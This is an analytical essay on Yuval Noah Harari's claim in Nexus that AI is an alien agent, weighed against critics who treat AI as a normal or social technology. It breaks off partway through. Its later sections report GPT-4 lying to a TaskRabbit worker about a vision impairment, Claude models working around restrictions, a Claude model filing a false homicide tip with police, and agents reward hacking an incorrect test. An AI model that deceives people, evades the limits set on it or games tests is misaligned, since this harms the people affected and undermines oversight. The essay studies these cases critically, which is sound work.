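# Harari's Nexus thesis that AI is an alien agent, not a tool

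## What Nexus says about information and why it calls AI an alien agent

*Nexus: A Brief History of Information Networks from the Stone Age to AI* is a 2024 book by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. It argues that AI systems, unlike any earlier technology, make decisions and come up with ideas by themselves, so people should stop thinking of them as tools. Harari calls them alien agents. He holds that they are joining the networks through which people govern, trade and worship, and that this endangers democracy and human control. He has continued to restate the thesis in talks up to late 2026.

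Harari, born in 1976, took his doctorate at Oxford in 2002 and has taught history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He is also a research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Sapiens*, *Homo Deus* and his other books have sold more than 50 million copies. He and his husband, Itzik Yahav, founded Sapienship, an education and storytelling company. Harari approaches AI as a historian, and *Nexus* (Harari, 2024) covers the making of the Bible, the early modern witch hunts, Nazism and Stalinism before turning to the computer. He builds a theory of information from those cases, and his argument about AI relies on it.

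### Information as connection

In *Nexus*, Harari calls it the naive view of information to believe that more information leads to truth, and that truth leads to power and the wisdom to use it. He finds this view in Ronald Reagan's 1989 prediction that the microchip would bring down totalitarian control, and in Google's mission to organise the world's information. People who hold it believe that more information is the cure for both honest mistakes and lies. Harari grants that this often works. Around 1797, only about half of German children lived to fifteen. By 2020 the figure was 99.5 per cent, and he thinks this gain would have been impossible without collecting and sharing medical data.

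Harari defines information as whatever connects separate points into a network, whether the points are lovers, soldiers or cells. Most information, he argues, makes no attempt to represent reality. He uses the example of astrology, which Roman emperors took so seriously that they consulted astrologers before making decisions and made casting a reigning emperor's horoscope a capital offence. A theory that treats astrology only as a mistake cannot explain its effect on history. Music is a clearer example, since a marching song is neither true nor false and still keeps an army in step.

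Harari is not a relativist, since he defines truth as an accurate account of some aspects of a single reality that everyone shares. He also rejects the populist view that information is only a weapon in a struggle for power. His examples show that false or contentless material can bind people together on a very large scale, but he offers no count to show that most information is of that sort. His argument about AI depends only on the claim that such material can bind people together.

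Harari argues that truth does not win just because more information is in circulation. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview with *Noema* editor Nathan Gardels, he explains that truth takes more time and effort to produce than fiction. A historian who wants to write accurately about the Roman Empire may spend ten years learning Latin, Greek and how to read inscriptions, and must then work out whether an inscription by Augustus is propaganda. A novelist can write down the first thing that comes to mind. Fiction can also be as simple and flattering as its author likes, while the truth is complicated and often painful. When a society is flooded with information, the fiction therefore crowds out the truth. In a passage that appears in Goodreads' *Nexus Quotes*, Harari says that truth tends to lose a completely free information fight. His remedy is to fund institutions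 that work to establish the truth, such as universities, newspapers and courts.

Besides truth, a society needs order, meaning that large numbers of people keep working together, and Harari thinks order usually matters more. His example is the atom bomb. Even the most brilliant physicist in the world cannot build one by herself. She needs miners to dig uranium in some distant country, people to design the reactor and the centrifuges, and farmers to feed everyone involved. The bomb will not explode if the project ignores the facts of physics, but those facts give a miner no reason to dig. Harari told Gardels that the millions of helpers are united by a story, such as a religion, an ideology or a national myth. The story's accuracy matters much less than the accuracy of the physics. He says this is why experts in nuclear physics usually take their orders from experts in ideology, as they did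 from Communist ideologues in the Soviet Union.

One objection is that miners dig for wages, or because someone forces them to. Harari can answer this because he counts money and law among the shared fictions, but "story" then covers nearly every arrangement by which people cooperate. That breadth will matter when he argues that whatever masters stories can master institutions.

### Dictatorship and democracy as networks

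Harari applies the same theory to politics. He thinks the difference between dictatorship and democracy lies in how information flows, which he considers deeper than the difference in values people usually point to. A dictatorship is a centralised network in which all information is supposed to go to one hub, where one person makes the decisions and from which all orders are sent. A democracy is a distributed network. In the United States, a lot of information reaches Washington, but companies, voluntary associations and private citizens make most decisions without asking the government, and much of what they tell one another never passes through it.

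Democracies also keep what Harari calls self-correcting mechanisms, which let an institution find and repair its own mistakes. The most familiar is elections, in which voters hand power to a party for a limited term on condition that it gives the power back. If they chose badly, they can choose again. Elections fail when the people in office control everything else. Most dictators still hold them every few years and win with 90 per cent of the vote. Harari therefore insists on independent courts and a free press as well. A democratic network can also break up if citizens come to see their rivals as enemies or share no common story, and Harari calls the result anarchy rather than democracy.

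Strong self-correcting mechanisms can destabilise a network from within. In the book, Harari contrasts the sciences, where these mechanisms are strong, with the Catholic Church, where they are weak, and concedes that the Church may be the most successful institution in history by longevity, spread and power. He therefore defends the mechanisms as a way to avoid calamities, with the witch hunts as his standard example of what happens without them, and does not promise that self-correcting societies outlast the rest.

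The twentieth century seemed to settle the matter in favour of the distributed model. Harari told Gardels that officials at the centre of the Soviet Union could not process so much information fast enough, made bad economic decisions and had no way to correct them, while in the United States decisions were made in many places and voters could replace whoever got them wrong. This explanation depends on humans being overwhelmed by too much information at once, which a machine at the centre might not be. That possibility is one reason Harari, a historian of information networks, came to write about AI.

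### The argument about AI

Harari makes his case in pieces, across the book and several talks. Put in order, it has five steps.

1. Every earlier technology left the decision about its use to a person. Someone chose what the printing press would print and which city the atom bomb would destroy.
2. AI systems select actions and produce content that their makers did not specify. Harari's cases include Facebook's algorithms in Myanmar in 2016–17 and a test in which GPT-4, a language model, got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.
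3. Anything that selects and produces in this way is a member of the information network. A press or a radio set is only a channel between members.
4. Language holds institutions together. Armies, churches, courts and currencies exist because great numbers of strangers accept the same words.
5. Power can therefore pass from people to whatever masters language.

The claim about membership draws on the theory of information. For most of history, the people in a network were linked either by telling each other stories or by writing and reading documents. Documents allowed people who would never meet to cooperate, and kingdoms ran on tax lists and decrees, but a decree had no effect until somebody read it and acted. Computers can remove the need for a human reader. *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, an online summary of the book, describes AI as the first technology to form chains from computer to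 computer that bypass human intermediaries.

A bank's program might score a loan applicant and refuse her. A credit agency's program then records the refusal, and months later a letting agent's program reads the record and turns her down for a flat, all without an employee of any of the three firms opening her file. The example shows why Harari finds the word "channel" inadequate, though it doesn't show that people have lost control, since people wrote the programs and chose to install them. Unlike a telegraph wire, which delivers the message it receives, each program takes in one message and issues a different one that has consequences. Harari expects a great many such programs, and told Gardels to picture millions or billions of AI agents spread through banks, universities and armies, not one big supercomputer.

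Harari's fullest statement on language is his January 2026 talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the transcript of which was published with Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). In the talk, he said that AI will take over everything made of words, including law, books and religion. His example was Judaism, which places ultimate authority in texts. He argued that an AI can easily remember every word of every Jewish book, which no rabbi can do. After the talk, he told the moderator, Irene Tracey, that engineers can make weapons and soldiers can wield them, but building an army requires using words to persuade thousands of strangers to cooperate. Until a few years ago, he said, nothing on Earth except humans could use words.

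Harari's conclusion is stronger than his premises support. Knowing every statute and precedent by heart would not make someone a judge. A ruling binds because officials and citizens accept the court's authority, as Harari's own account of shared stories would lead one to expect. His premises support a weaker but still substantial claim, that AI systems can gain power over institutions to the extent that people give authority to the words they produce. This is why he puts so much weight, in Davos and elsewhere, on what societies choose to permit, including whether the law should recognise AIs as legal persons.

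### What he means by "agent" and "alien"

Harari defines an agent by contrast with a tool, which is something whose every use a person decides. The prologue to *Nexus* calls knives and bombs "dumb tools" because they cannot process information and so cannot choose whom to kill. AI can process information by itself, so it can replace people in making decisions. Harari's definition of an agent also includes the ability to create new ideas. He holds that AI already makes art and scientific discoveries by itself, whereas gramophones played music but did not compose it, and microscopes showed people their cells but did not synthesise drugs.

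So far this might also cover a thermostat, which turns the heating on by itself. Harari excludes such devices by adding that an AI must learn and change by itself. If its makers can anticipate everything it will do, he told Gardels, "then it is not AI." This condition draws a usable distinction, but it also makes unpredictability part of the definition of AI, so nobody can discover by experiment that AI, in his sense, is unpredictable. Evidence can still show which products sold as AI qualify, and how far their behaviour departs from what their makers intended.

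Harari likes to read AI as "alien intelligence". He explained to Gardels that such a system thinks, decides and handles information "in a fundamentally different way than humans", and added that it is not even organic. Nexus describes what this physical difference might mean in practice. Silicon chips escape many of the limits that biochemistry sets for the brain, so a computer can spy without sleeping and a silicon despot need never die.

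At Davos, Harari seemed to loosen his claim that AI processes information in a fundamentally different way from humans. In reply to people who dismiss language models as glorified autocomplete because they predict the next word, he asked whether the human mind does anything so different. He invited his listeners to watch the next word appear in their own heads and say where it came from. If thinking means putting words in order, he said, AI already does it better than many people. That is a fair reply to the sceptics, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim of a fundamental difference. He can keep both only if AI is alien for some reason other than how it handles words, for instance because it lacks a body and feelings.

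Harari does not attribute feelings to AI. "We have zero evidence that AIs can feel anything," he said in the same talk. In his view, an AI can describe love better than any poet because it has read all the poems, but the description is just words. He also said that AIs are obviously not persons and have neither body nor mind. His argument does not require consciousness, because a program can refuse someone a mortgage whether or not it is conscious.

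Harari's definition of an agent does not require it to want anything, but he sometimes attributes motives to AI. In the session that Digital Watch transcribed, he said that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive" and compared them to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom King Vortigern brought to Britain to fight the Picts and the Scots, a story he called part myth and part history. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it. The comparison depends on the mercenaries' desire for land, so it adds a premise about AI's motives that Harari would have to establish separately.

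In the prologue, Harari describes two real dangers from AI, and says the Hollywood picture of rebellious machines shooting people in the streets is unlikely and distracts from them. The first danger is that AI sharpens conflicts between human powers, dividing them with what he calls a Silicon Curtain. The second is that the curtain falls between all of humanity and the algorithms that run its affairs, which people can no longer understand or stop. This could happen without a machine rebelling, because people would hand over one decision after another to what he calls AI bureaucrats.

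### How the wording changed

Harari did not always deny that AI is a tool. His 2023 essay for *The Economist*, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, refers to "new AI tools". He was alarmed by AI's use of language, and wrote that by learning to generate words, sounds and images, it had hacked the operating system of civilisation. At the CogX festival in London that September, he called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", according to Taylor (2023) in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*. He contrasted it with the atom bomb, which cannot decide anything, since a human being decided to bomb Hiroshima. He also spoke of an alien species coming from California rather than outer space.

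In the prologue of *Nexus*, Harari calls AI "the first technology in history" that can make decisions and create new ideas by itself. A few lines later he writes, "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent," a claim he repeated in a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a commentary on it or compose a new holy book, and that AI can do both.

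Both at CogX in September 2023 and in Nexus, Harari said that AI can make decisions, and the book adds that it can create new ideas. At CogX he still called AI a tool, but in Nexus he says that something with these abilities is not one. The dispute over his slogan is therefore partly about the word "tool". A critic could agree that AI systems select actions nobody specified and still call them tools, as Harari did at CogX.

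By Davos, Harari had turned the knife from an example of a dumb tool into an image of AI, a knife that "can decide by itself" whether to slice a salad or kill someone. He added that this knife can invent new kinds of knives and can lie. The image is more vivid than anything in the book but less exact, because it suggests a single machine deciding whether to kill, while most of his worked examples involve software that ranks posts or scores applicants.

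Harari's most recent statements include two conversations from the autumn of 2026. In *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), published on 18 November by the Microsoft magazine The Humanist Review, he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, discuss whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. Six weeks earlier, on 5 October, he appeared in London with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said there that AIs are "agents, not tools", and defined a tool as "something in our hands that empowers us". But a system can empower people without being in their hands. For example, a program that approves loans without supervision is out of the bank manager's hands, but it may still make the bank much more powerful.

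## Why critics say people still make the decisions

*Nexus* divided its reviewers. Kirkus gave Harari's book a starred review and recommended starting with it among the many books on AI. In *Pulling Back the Silicon Curtain*, his New York Times review, Duncan thought Harari took too long to reach AI but was useful and well informed on the subject. In *Out of the loop* (Australian Book Review, 2024), Robyn Arianrhod called the historical perspective fresh but said Harari cherry-picked at times.

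Others were harsher. In his Atlantic review, *Yuval Noah Harari’s Apocalyptic Vision*, Immerwahr (2024) compared Harari to Silicon Valley's ideal chatbot for boiling all of history down to bullet points. The Week quotes Immerwahr on Harari's "taste for provocative simplifications". In *The Doom Nexus*, the historian Ferguson (2025) attributed the book's alarm about AI to "shallow scholarship". Steven Poole in the Guardian and Ball (2024) in the Spectator, in *Is now the most exciting point in human history?*, were also hostile. But not all of Harari's critics doubt that AI acts. In *HARARI’S 2030s*, the philosopher Žižek (2026) shares his premise that language has begun to function "as its own agent" and disputes only his picture of the world in 2030.

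### The objections to his history

An obvious complaint about the naive view of information is that almost nobody holds it. Harari cites Reagan and Google, who were optimistic about information, but neither example shows that anyone believed more of it always leads to truth. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a libertarian review, accuses him of downplaying free speech, but even it describes science as open inquiry combined with intense debate and an insistence on settling disputes by evidence.

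Harari's best reply is that people can act on a belief they would never defend as a theory. A company that answers every complaint about lies on its platform by making it easier to post is acting on the naive view of information, even if its executives would reject that view when asked. His criticism therefore applies to real behavior, though less widely than he suggests, and his argument about AI doesn't need it to apply more widely.

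The critics have a stronger case on print. Science builds on itself partly because researchers in different cities can check the same printed table, which was very hard when scribes added new mistakes with every copy. Harari, who stresses that the printing press spread the fear of witches, can grant this and point out that the same presses turned out witch-hunting manuals, so something else must explain why scientists corrected their errors and witch-hunters did not. His explanation is "curation institutions" that reward scepticism and innovation. Reason's reviewer objects that a faculty of moral philosophers would also fit that description, yet makes no objective progress. This objection counts against curation as a definition of science, but not as one of its causes. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) say that formal science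 depended on coffee houses, rapid mail, journals and peer review, which include both institutions and ways of distributing written work.

Print was probably necessary for cumulative science but not sufficient. A technology can spread many falsehoods through a society and still be essential to the search for truth. Harari's history gives no reason to expect that AI will only spread falsehoods. He doesn't pretend to be even-handed, and Duncan quotes his explanation that AI entrepreneurs already give the public enough rosy predictions.

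The same reviewer in Reason argues that the Roman Republic fell partly because its information networks were so good, whereas Harari blames inadequate networks. During nine years of fighting in Gaul, Julius Caesar rushed his *Commentaries* home, where large audiences probably heard them read aloud. Harari sometimes makes the softer claim that Rome could not have run a mass democracy across an empire, which the reviewer partly accepts. Harari could add that a general's dispatches carry one man's words to many listeners but carry no replies, while democracy, as he describes it, needs people to talk to each other.

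Ball criticizes Harari's definition of information. If information is whatever connects, he says, then tying two pieces of glassware together makes the string information. Harari more fully defines information as something that creates "new realities by tying together disparate things". The string can be excluded under that definition, because the tied glasses do nothing they did not do before, while soldiers who hear a march change their step. Requiring a new reality makes the word useful again, but Harari then has to drop his claim that information "always connects". A letter that nobody opens connects no one, yet most people would still say it contains information.

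A reader could accept all these corrections and still think Harari is right about AI. Ball's other criticism, more relevant here, is that Facebook's unwillingness to change its recommendation engine, or to hire enough moderators in places such as Myanmar, came down to "human decisions". Two groups of scholars have built general accounts of AI around a similar idea, though mostly not in response to Harari.

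### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to treating AI as a separate species, which is close to what Harari means by "alien". They also reject the notion of AI "as an agent in determining its future", and see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. The phrase "normal technology" is a description of present AI, a prediction and a recommendation. These need different evidence, because people may be able to keep control but not make the effort.

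Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but argue that people would lose control only if capable systems first acquired a great deal of power. They say that those who fear superintelligence have lost hope of preventing this and try to ensure that powerful systems will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from getting that power.

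They are specific about how to do it. Someone who has to approve every action of a program soon becomes a rubber stamp, or loses out to a competitor who skips the approvals. So they look for methods between that extreme and leaving safety to the program:

- Auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitors bring in a person when its behaviour departs from what they expected.
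- Circuit breakers stop it at a set threshold.
- "Least privilege", a rule from computer security, gives it only the access that its task requires.
- Designers make its actions reversible where they can.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. A bank could set such limits by checking a sample of its loan program's refusals every month, letting applicants appeal, and switching the program off if its refusals began to drift. The program would still make decisions that no employee had specified, but people would have chosen what it could decide and could take that power back.

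Harari could accept nearly all of this as advice, but he is less confident that institutions will follow it. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *哈拉瑞倫敦談AI*, summarises an article in which Harari argued that an AI capable in only one field can gain influence through a large organisation's routine work, such as payroll, contracts and data. Once the process is opaque, outsiders struggle to trace how anyone reached a decision. On this account, the AI's power comes less from its abilities than from the organisation's habit of passing work to it.

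Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage that habit, with regulation filling the gaps, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, with a reputation for caution, leads the field in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they single out social media as an exception, and their account of safety races suggests this is because companies neglect safety when other people suffer the consequences. A car company can lose its licence after a crash, but when a feed spreads hatred or a loan program turns away a sound borrower, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Harari's main examples are feeds and loan programs, where market pressure is weakest. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, though Harari expects AI agents in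 armies, among other places.

They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, which bears on his claim that power passes to whatever masters language. They discount experiments in which persuaded subjects lost nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that went to charity. Demanding higher stakes is reasonable for dangerous acts, but politics often depends on persuading people to do things that require little sacrifice, such as voting.

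By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had accepted that AI systems can do a great deal unattended. That May, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after their paper, they and three colleagues examined Google's statement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They found that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still took the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. In another post that week, they explained that they expect slow economic change because organisations adopt technology slowly, but that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. They propose to counter misuse through resilience, by spreading defences across society instead of restricting what companies may release.

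These posts leave little dispute about whether the systems can work alone, but more about who sets their limits. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what role human brains will have left. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will specify tasks and oversee the systems that carry them out. People would then have the kind of control a board has over a company, and like a board, they could be badly informed.

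### AI as print, markets and bureaucracy

Farrell and colleagues, who come from political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, think it is a mistake to view large AI models primarily as intelligent agents. They group the models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, all of which let people use what other people know. Their most helpful comparison is with the market price, which reduces countless facts about costs, stocks and wants to one number and discards the rest. Buyers and sellers can act on that number without knowing those facts. A language model similarly compresses a huge amount of human writing, losing some of the detail, and lets users rearrange the result. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

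Critics argue that an intelligent agent must perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and then design new goals. Language models, they argue, only sample and generate text. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) say it is a category error to expect large models to grow into agents with motives of their own. They add that people have long talked about bureaucracies, nations and markets as if these had intentions, and now do the same with AI.

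AI can do harm even if people still make the decisions, as Farrell and Shalizi show with the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators could buy poor grain cheaply, mix in just enough good grain to lift the whole lot into a better grade, and sell it for more. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to organise against a system that looked technical. The grades helped move money from farmers to elevator owners even though they made no decisions. Much of the harm Harari fears could come about in the same way, even if AI is not an agent.

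Farrell and Shalizi also give a reason to doubt that software can take over the work of officials. A public office usually has several goals that no common scale can measure. The Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era American agency, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. A language model asked to balance two such goals will produce an answer, but there is no general way to measure how well it balanced them. The choice is political whether a person or a model makes it. This is a good argument against expecting AI to make such decisions correctly, but it doesn't show that people will keep making them.

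Harari has more in common with these scholars than his slogan suggests, since he also treats states and markets as ways of processing information. He would say that a person decides on every purchase and sale in a traditional market, whereas one program can now act on another's output with no person between them. Farrell and colleagues can answer that people wrote the training text and rated the outputs, but a stranger whose old cover letter went into the training data did not choose the sentence a chatbot writes today. In early 2025 they could also note that even the newest models regularly began from dialogue with their users, but the long unattended runs of 2026 have weakened that point. Their point about goals is stronger. Unlike Harari, they require an agent to form new goals, and Google's agents worked by themselves towards an end that people had set out in thousands of lines.

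### Agency without intelligence or motives

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that systems such as ChatGPT can act successfully without any intelligence, because engineers have separated the ability to act from the need to understand. He therefore agrees with Harari that AI is an agent, but not that it is an alien intelligence. This disagreement leaves most of Harari's argument intact, because that argument depends on what the systems do.

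Mustafa Suleyman, whose conversation with Harari was published by The Humanist Review in November 2026, holds that developers should build AI without motives of its own. If they can, then a company chooses whether its AI has agency in the fuller sense that includes motives. This weakens Harari's comparison of AI with Vortigern's mercenaries, but not his definition of an agent, which requires no motives. Some developers may also not follow Suleyman's advice, and training may not reliably produce such a system.

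### Who answers for the machine

If agency is partly a design choice, calling a system an agent can draw attention away from its designers. A bank that tells a customer "the algorithm refused you" is blaming the algorithm for the bank's own decision. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers and deployers to carry the primary responsibility for preventing accidents. Arianrhod also blames politicians. She faults ministers for handing compassion and due diligence to an algorithm in Robodebt, an Australian scheme meant to catch welfare cheats. She calls the algorithms AI, but the scheme mostly averaged a year's income over fortnights. That involves no learning, so it seems officials can do great harm with software that Harari would not call an agent.

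Killian Fox noted in his Observer review that Harari hardly mentions capitalism, and Arianrhod noted that he does not link the problems of AI to neo-liberalism. This criticism applies more to the book than to his later interviews. In Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), a Slovenian interview, Harari explains why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. He told Abe (2026), in *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia*, that such companies consider compassion, empathy and democracy irrelevant.

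Harari holds that firms should answer for what their algorithms do. In a line from *Nexus* that Duncan quotes, he says that when the tech giants "set their hearts on designing better algorithms", they can usually do it. That is a good reason to hold them responsible, but it weakens his claim that AI is an agent rather than a tool. If a company can usually fix an algorithm when it wants to, the company still controls it, and Ball is right to call the failure to fix it a human decision.

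Still, someone else can be responsible for an agent's acts. Employers are commonly liable for harm their employees do at work, and in many legal systems the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable however careful they were. The risk is that a company will use the unpredictability in Harari's definition of AI as an excuse, arguing in court that it could not have foreseen the damage. Legislators can remove that defence by making companies liable for releasing systems whose behaviour they could not predict.

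### Testing the definition

Applied strictly, Harari's conditions (unspecified decisions and ideas, and learning by itself) sort some familiar cases in ways he may not want.

| Case | Outcomes that no person specified | Learns by itself | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Yes | No | No |
| Feed in date order | No | No | No |
| Feed ranker that relearns from clicks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it need not have ideas |
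| Chatbot between updates | Yes | Only within a conversation | Arguable |
| Sheepdog | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same terms as the ranker |
| Corporation | Yes | Through its staff | Arguable |

The learning condition is essential because dice are unpredictable too, and they are not agents. But Farrell and Shalizi note that the models behind advertising and social media are cheap to re-estimate, so companies can change them quickly, while the largest language models cost so much to train that companies update them only at long intervals. A feed ranker can therefore meet the learning condition more fully than GPT-4 did when it got past the CAPTCHA. Harari can reply that a language model also learns temporarily from the text it is given. The ranker is a weaker example of an agent in another way, because it only puts other people's posts in order and has no ideas of its own. Since Harari counts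 Facebook's algorithms among his main cases, he must regard decisions without ideas as enough for agency.

If deciding and learning make something an agent, AI is not the first non-human agent, because animals do both. Some animals also maintain information networks without humans. Farrell and Shalizi describe how macaques exchange signals of submission, from which the troop forms a rough consensus about who would beat whom in a fight. Harari's narrower claim in the prologue, that AI is "the first technology in history" to make decisions, is easier to defend, although a sheepdog bred and trained for a job comes close to being such a technology. His best answer is that AI, unlike a dog, can use language, for example to draft a contract.

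Corporations draft contracts, own property and sue, and a committee vote can produce a policy that none of its members would have chosen alone. Harari could reply that every step inside a corporation has so far gone through a person. That was true of a bank whose clerks read each application, but it becomes less true as the bank hands more steps to programs.

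## Whether AI systems make decisions and create ideas by themselves

People arguing about whether AI makes decisions by itself often confuse choosing a goal with choosing how to reach it. A taxi passenger chooses the destination and leaves the choice of streets to the driver. A system that finds its own way to a goal people gave it already counts as an agent under Harari's definition. His comparison of AI with Vortigern's mercenaries also requires AI to adopt a new goal of its own, as the mercenaries did.

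### Facebook's feed in Myanmar

In 2016 and 2017, Myanmar's army and local mobs killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove some 700,000 into Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading on Facebook for years. The company later acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Harari thinks this admission shifts most of the blame to users. In a passage of *Nexus* that appears in Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, he writes that it ignores "the problematic acts committed by Facebook's own algorithms".

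Harari told Gardels that social media companies gave their algorithms the task of increasing engagement, and the algorithms discovered that hate, fear and greed keep people on the site. "Nobody instructed the AIs to spread hatred and outrage," he said. In *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* (2024), an essay adapted from the book, Harari adds that the algorithms learned this by experimenting on millions of people and then promoted such content "deliberately".

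That last word goes too far. An engagement ranker estimates how likely a reader is to click on, share or answer each post, puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top, and revises its estimates based on what the reader does. It can promote hateful posts without having a category for hatred, because furious posts rise if they get more replies. The program chose more individual posts than any human editor could handle, and together those choices promoted hatred.

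Outside investigators differed over how much weight to give Facebook's ranking. The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar (2018) called Facebook a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, and the company's response slow and ineffective. It also called for an examination of how far the posts had led to actual violence. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) went further, finding that the company's algorithms had actively amplified content inciting violence against the Rohingya, though it still held the company responsible. The mission's word "instrument" is close to what Harari means by a tool, whereas Amnesty's finding is closer to his own account.

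Ball says that experts generally give Facebook a smaller part in the massacres than Harari does. If they are right, the feed did less harm, but it could still have selected the posts. Ball also objects that people decided to keep the recommendation engine and hire too few moderators. This objection is about who controlled the goal. People at Facebook chose engagement, and they could have dropped it once they learned what the feed was promoting.

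Myanmar therefore supports the claim that AI decides how to pursue a goal, but gives no sign of an AI setting its own goals. The company always had the power to change what the feed was for, though it was slow to use it. Harari nevertheless draws a larger conclusion from the case, writing in a line from *Nexus* that SuperSummary quotes that "power is shifting away from humans".

### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

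Harari's second case comes from tests that the non-profit Alignment Research Center ran on GPT-4 for its maker, OpenAI. As Harari tells it, GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and he helped. Harari concludes that GPT-4 has the equivalent of a "theory of mind", meaning that it can work out how things look to someone else and use this to manipulate them.

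The evaluators at the Alignment Research Center later published a six-page record of the run, *The TaskRabbit example*, in which people do much more of the work.

| Step | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Hiring a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a puzzle-solving service | Researchers, in the prompt |
| The TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 | Researchers, in the prompt |
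| The job description, the $20 fee and the choice of worker | GPT-4 |
| Typing and clicking in the browser | A researcher, on GPT-4's commands |
| Going back to the same worker when the login page showed a new puzzle | A researcher, who replaced GPT-4's own plan |
| Hiding that it was a robot, and the excuse about its eyesight | GPT-4 |
| A five-star review and a 10 per cent tip | GPT-4 |

GPT-4 first planned to delegate the login puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at reading images. A researcher replaced that step with a reminder that the human worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 still didn't get into the account, because the last puzzle had expired by the time it submitted the worker's answer.

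The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in 2023 that the popular story credited GPT-4 with much more independence than it had shown, since people had suggested TaskRabbit and prompted the model along the way. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, an essay that builds on her critique, asks how a program that needed help with a CAPTCHA could pay anyone, and points to the debit card. The evaluators say they helped GPT-4 past seemingly trivial obstacles because they were exploring what slightly better models might do. That was a reasonable way to look for future dangers, but a run with so much help is poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do alone.

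The lie is the part of Harari's story that holds up. No researcher told GPT-4 to deceive the worker, although researchers had given it a false name to use and told it in the prompt that it could not process images. GPT-4 presented that limitation as a human disability to explain its request. So it chose one important means within a plan that people had mostly laid out, but it had no part in choosing the goal.

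### Decisions in newer systems

GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors need far less help. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions Claude had taken on real websites that nobody at the company intended. In most of these cases, Claude was still doing the task people had given it, but it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In September Anthropic had similarly reported that, in incidents during security exercises, the models kept to the exercises they were given and in some cases tried to stop the task. The models were deciding how to carry out their tasks, including by means that people had tried to block.

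One of the October cases is harder to classify. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model came to a police page about an unsolved killing and wrote in its tip form that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had ruled out purchases, logins and anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

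Nobody had asked for a witness statement, so the model chose that goal itself. But it did so because people had asked it to think of tasks, much as a manager might tell a new employee to find something useful to do. The case therefore supports the claim that AI "sets its own goals" only in the sense that people delegated the choice to it. Even so, companies that give AI systems broad instructions let them choose goals as well as means, and may learn only afterwards what the systems chose. The police called Anthropic's two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

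Harari also expects computers to influence other computers with no person in between. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a language model session working on a task. Every agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish properly. An agent that cheated wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test required.

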